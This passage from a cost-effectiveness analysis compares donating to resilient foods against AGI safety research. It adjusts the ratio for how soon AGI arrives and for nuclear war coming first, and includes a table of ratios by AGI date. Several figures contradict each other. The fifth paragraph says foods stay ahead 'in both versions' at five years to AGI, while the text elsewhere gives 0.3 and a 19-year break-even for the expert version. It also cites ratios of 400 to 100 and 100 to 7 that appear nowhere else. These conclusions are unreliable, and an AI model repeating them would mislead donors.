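A donor who can divide a budget should also consider how quickly returns diminish. *Is extinction risk mitigation uniquely cost effective* gives the standard rule that, if every risk gets some of the money, the best division makes the last dollar spent on each equally valuable. The best test in the foods model is therefore the ratio for the 100 millionth dollar, where foods are 6 times as cost-effective as AGI safety in the survey version and 3 or 4 times as cost-effective in the expert version. The calculations below use a ratio of 4.

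The survival formula barely changes these ratios. In the survey version, the expected long-term loss over 20 years is about 13% from nuclear war and smaller food shortfalls together, and 5.5% from AGI. Each point of AGI loss that safety research averts therefore reduces the total loss by 0.87 points, and each point of loss that foods avert reduces it by about 0.945 points. This raises the ratio from 6 to about 6.5.

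The date of AGI matters far more. If the foods stop being useful once AGI arrives, and AGI is five years away, their average period of usefulness falls from 20 years to five in the survey version and from about 75 to five in the expert version. The gain from foods falls to a quarter of its previous value in the survey version and a fifteenth in the expert version, so the ratios become about 1.5 and 0.3. Foods would still be slightly ahead in the survey version, but AGI safety would be well ahead in the expert version.

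The next table repeats this rough calculation for some of the AGI dates discussed earlier. It is only an illustration, and it treats each average as a fixed number of years.

| AGI arrives in | Ratio, survey version | Ratio, expert version | Chance of war first at 0.6% a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 24 years | 6 | 1.3 | 13% |
| 16 years | 4.8 | 0.9 | 9% |
| 8 years | 2.4 | 0.4 | 5% |
| 5 years | 1.5 | 0.3 | 3% |

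Foods break even with AGI safety if AGI is a little over three years away in the survey version and about 19 years away in the expert version. The expert version is more sensitive to early AGI because Sandberg's inputs make the foods useful for much longer. Even if AGI is five years away, foods are still the better use of the next dollar spent now in both versions, though their advantage over AGI safety falls from a ratio of about 400 to 100 in the survey version and from about 100 to 7 in the expert version.

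The last column corrects in the other direction, for wars that come before AGI and make safety research useless. If AGI is 20 years away, the chance of such a war is 11%, so the value of safety research falls by at most about 11%, and a ratio of 6 rises to at most 6.7. The reduction is probably smaller, because most wars would only delay AGI, and survivors could still use some of the research. If AGI is five years away, the correction is at most 3%.

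Denkenberger and colleagues' ranking can therefore reverse once the model includes the chance that AGI prevents a war, but it barely changes when the model includes the chance that a war stops AGI, which is the example they gave of their separate universes.

All of this assumes that benefits are proportional to time, so five years of preparedness are worth a quarter as much as 20. This overstates the benefit of foods if AGI comes soon, because the plans and research also take time. If they took the first two of the five years, the ratios would fall to 0.9 and 0.2, and AGI safety would be ahead in both versions.

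The calculation also leaves the gain per dollar from AGI safety unchanged. If AGI were only five years away, a new researcher would spend part of that time learning the field, which would make safety research less productive and improve the ratio for foods. But someone who expects AGI that soon may think it more dangerous than the model's 5.5% loss implies. If the loss were 11% and research averted the same share of it, the gain from AGI safety would double and every ratio in the table would roughly halve.
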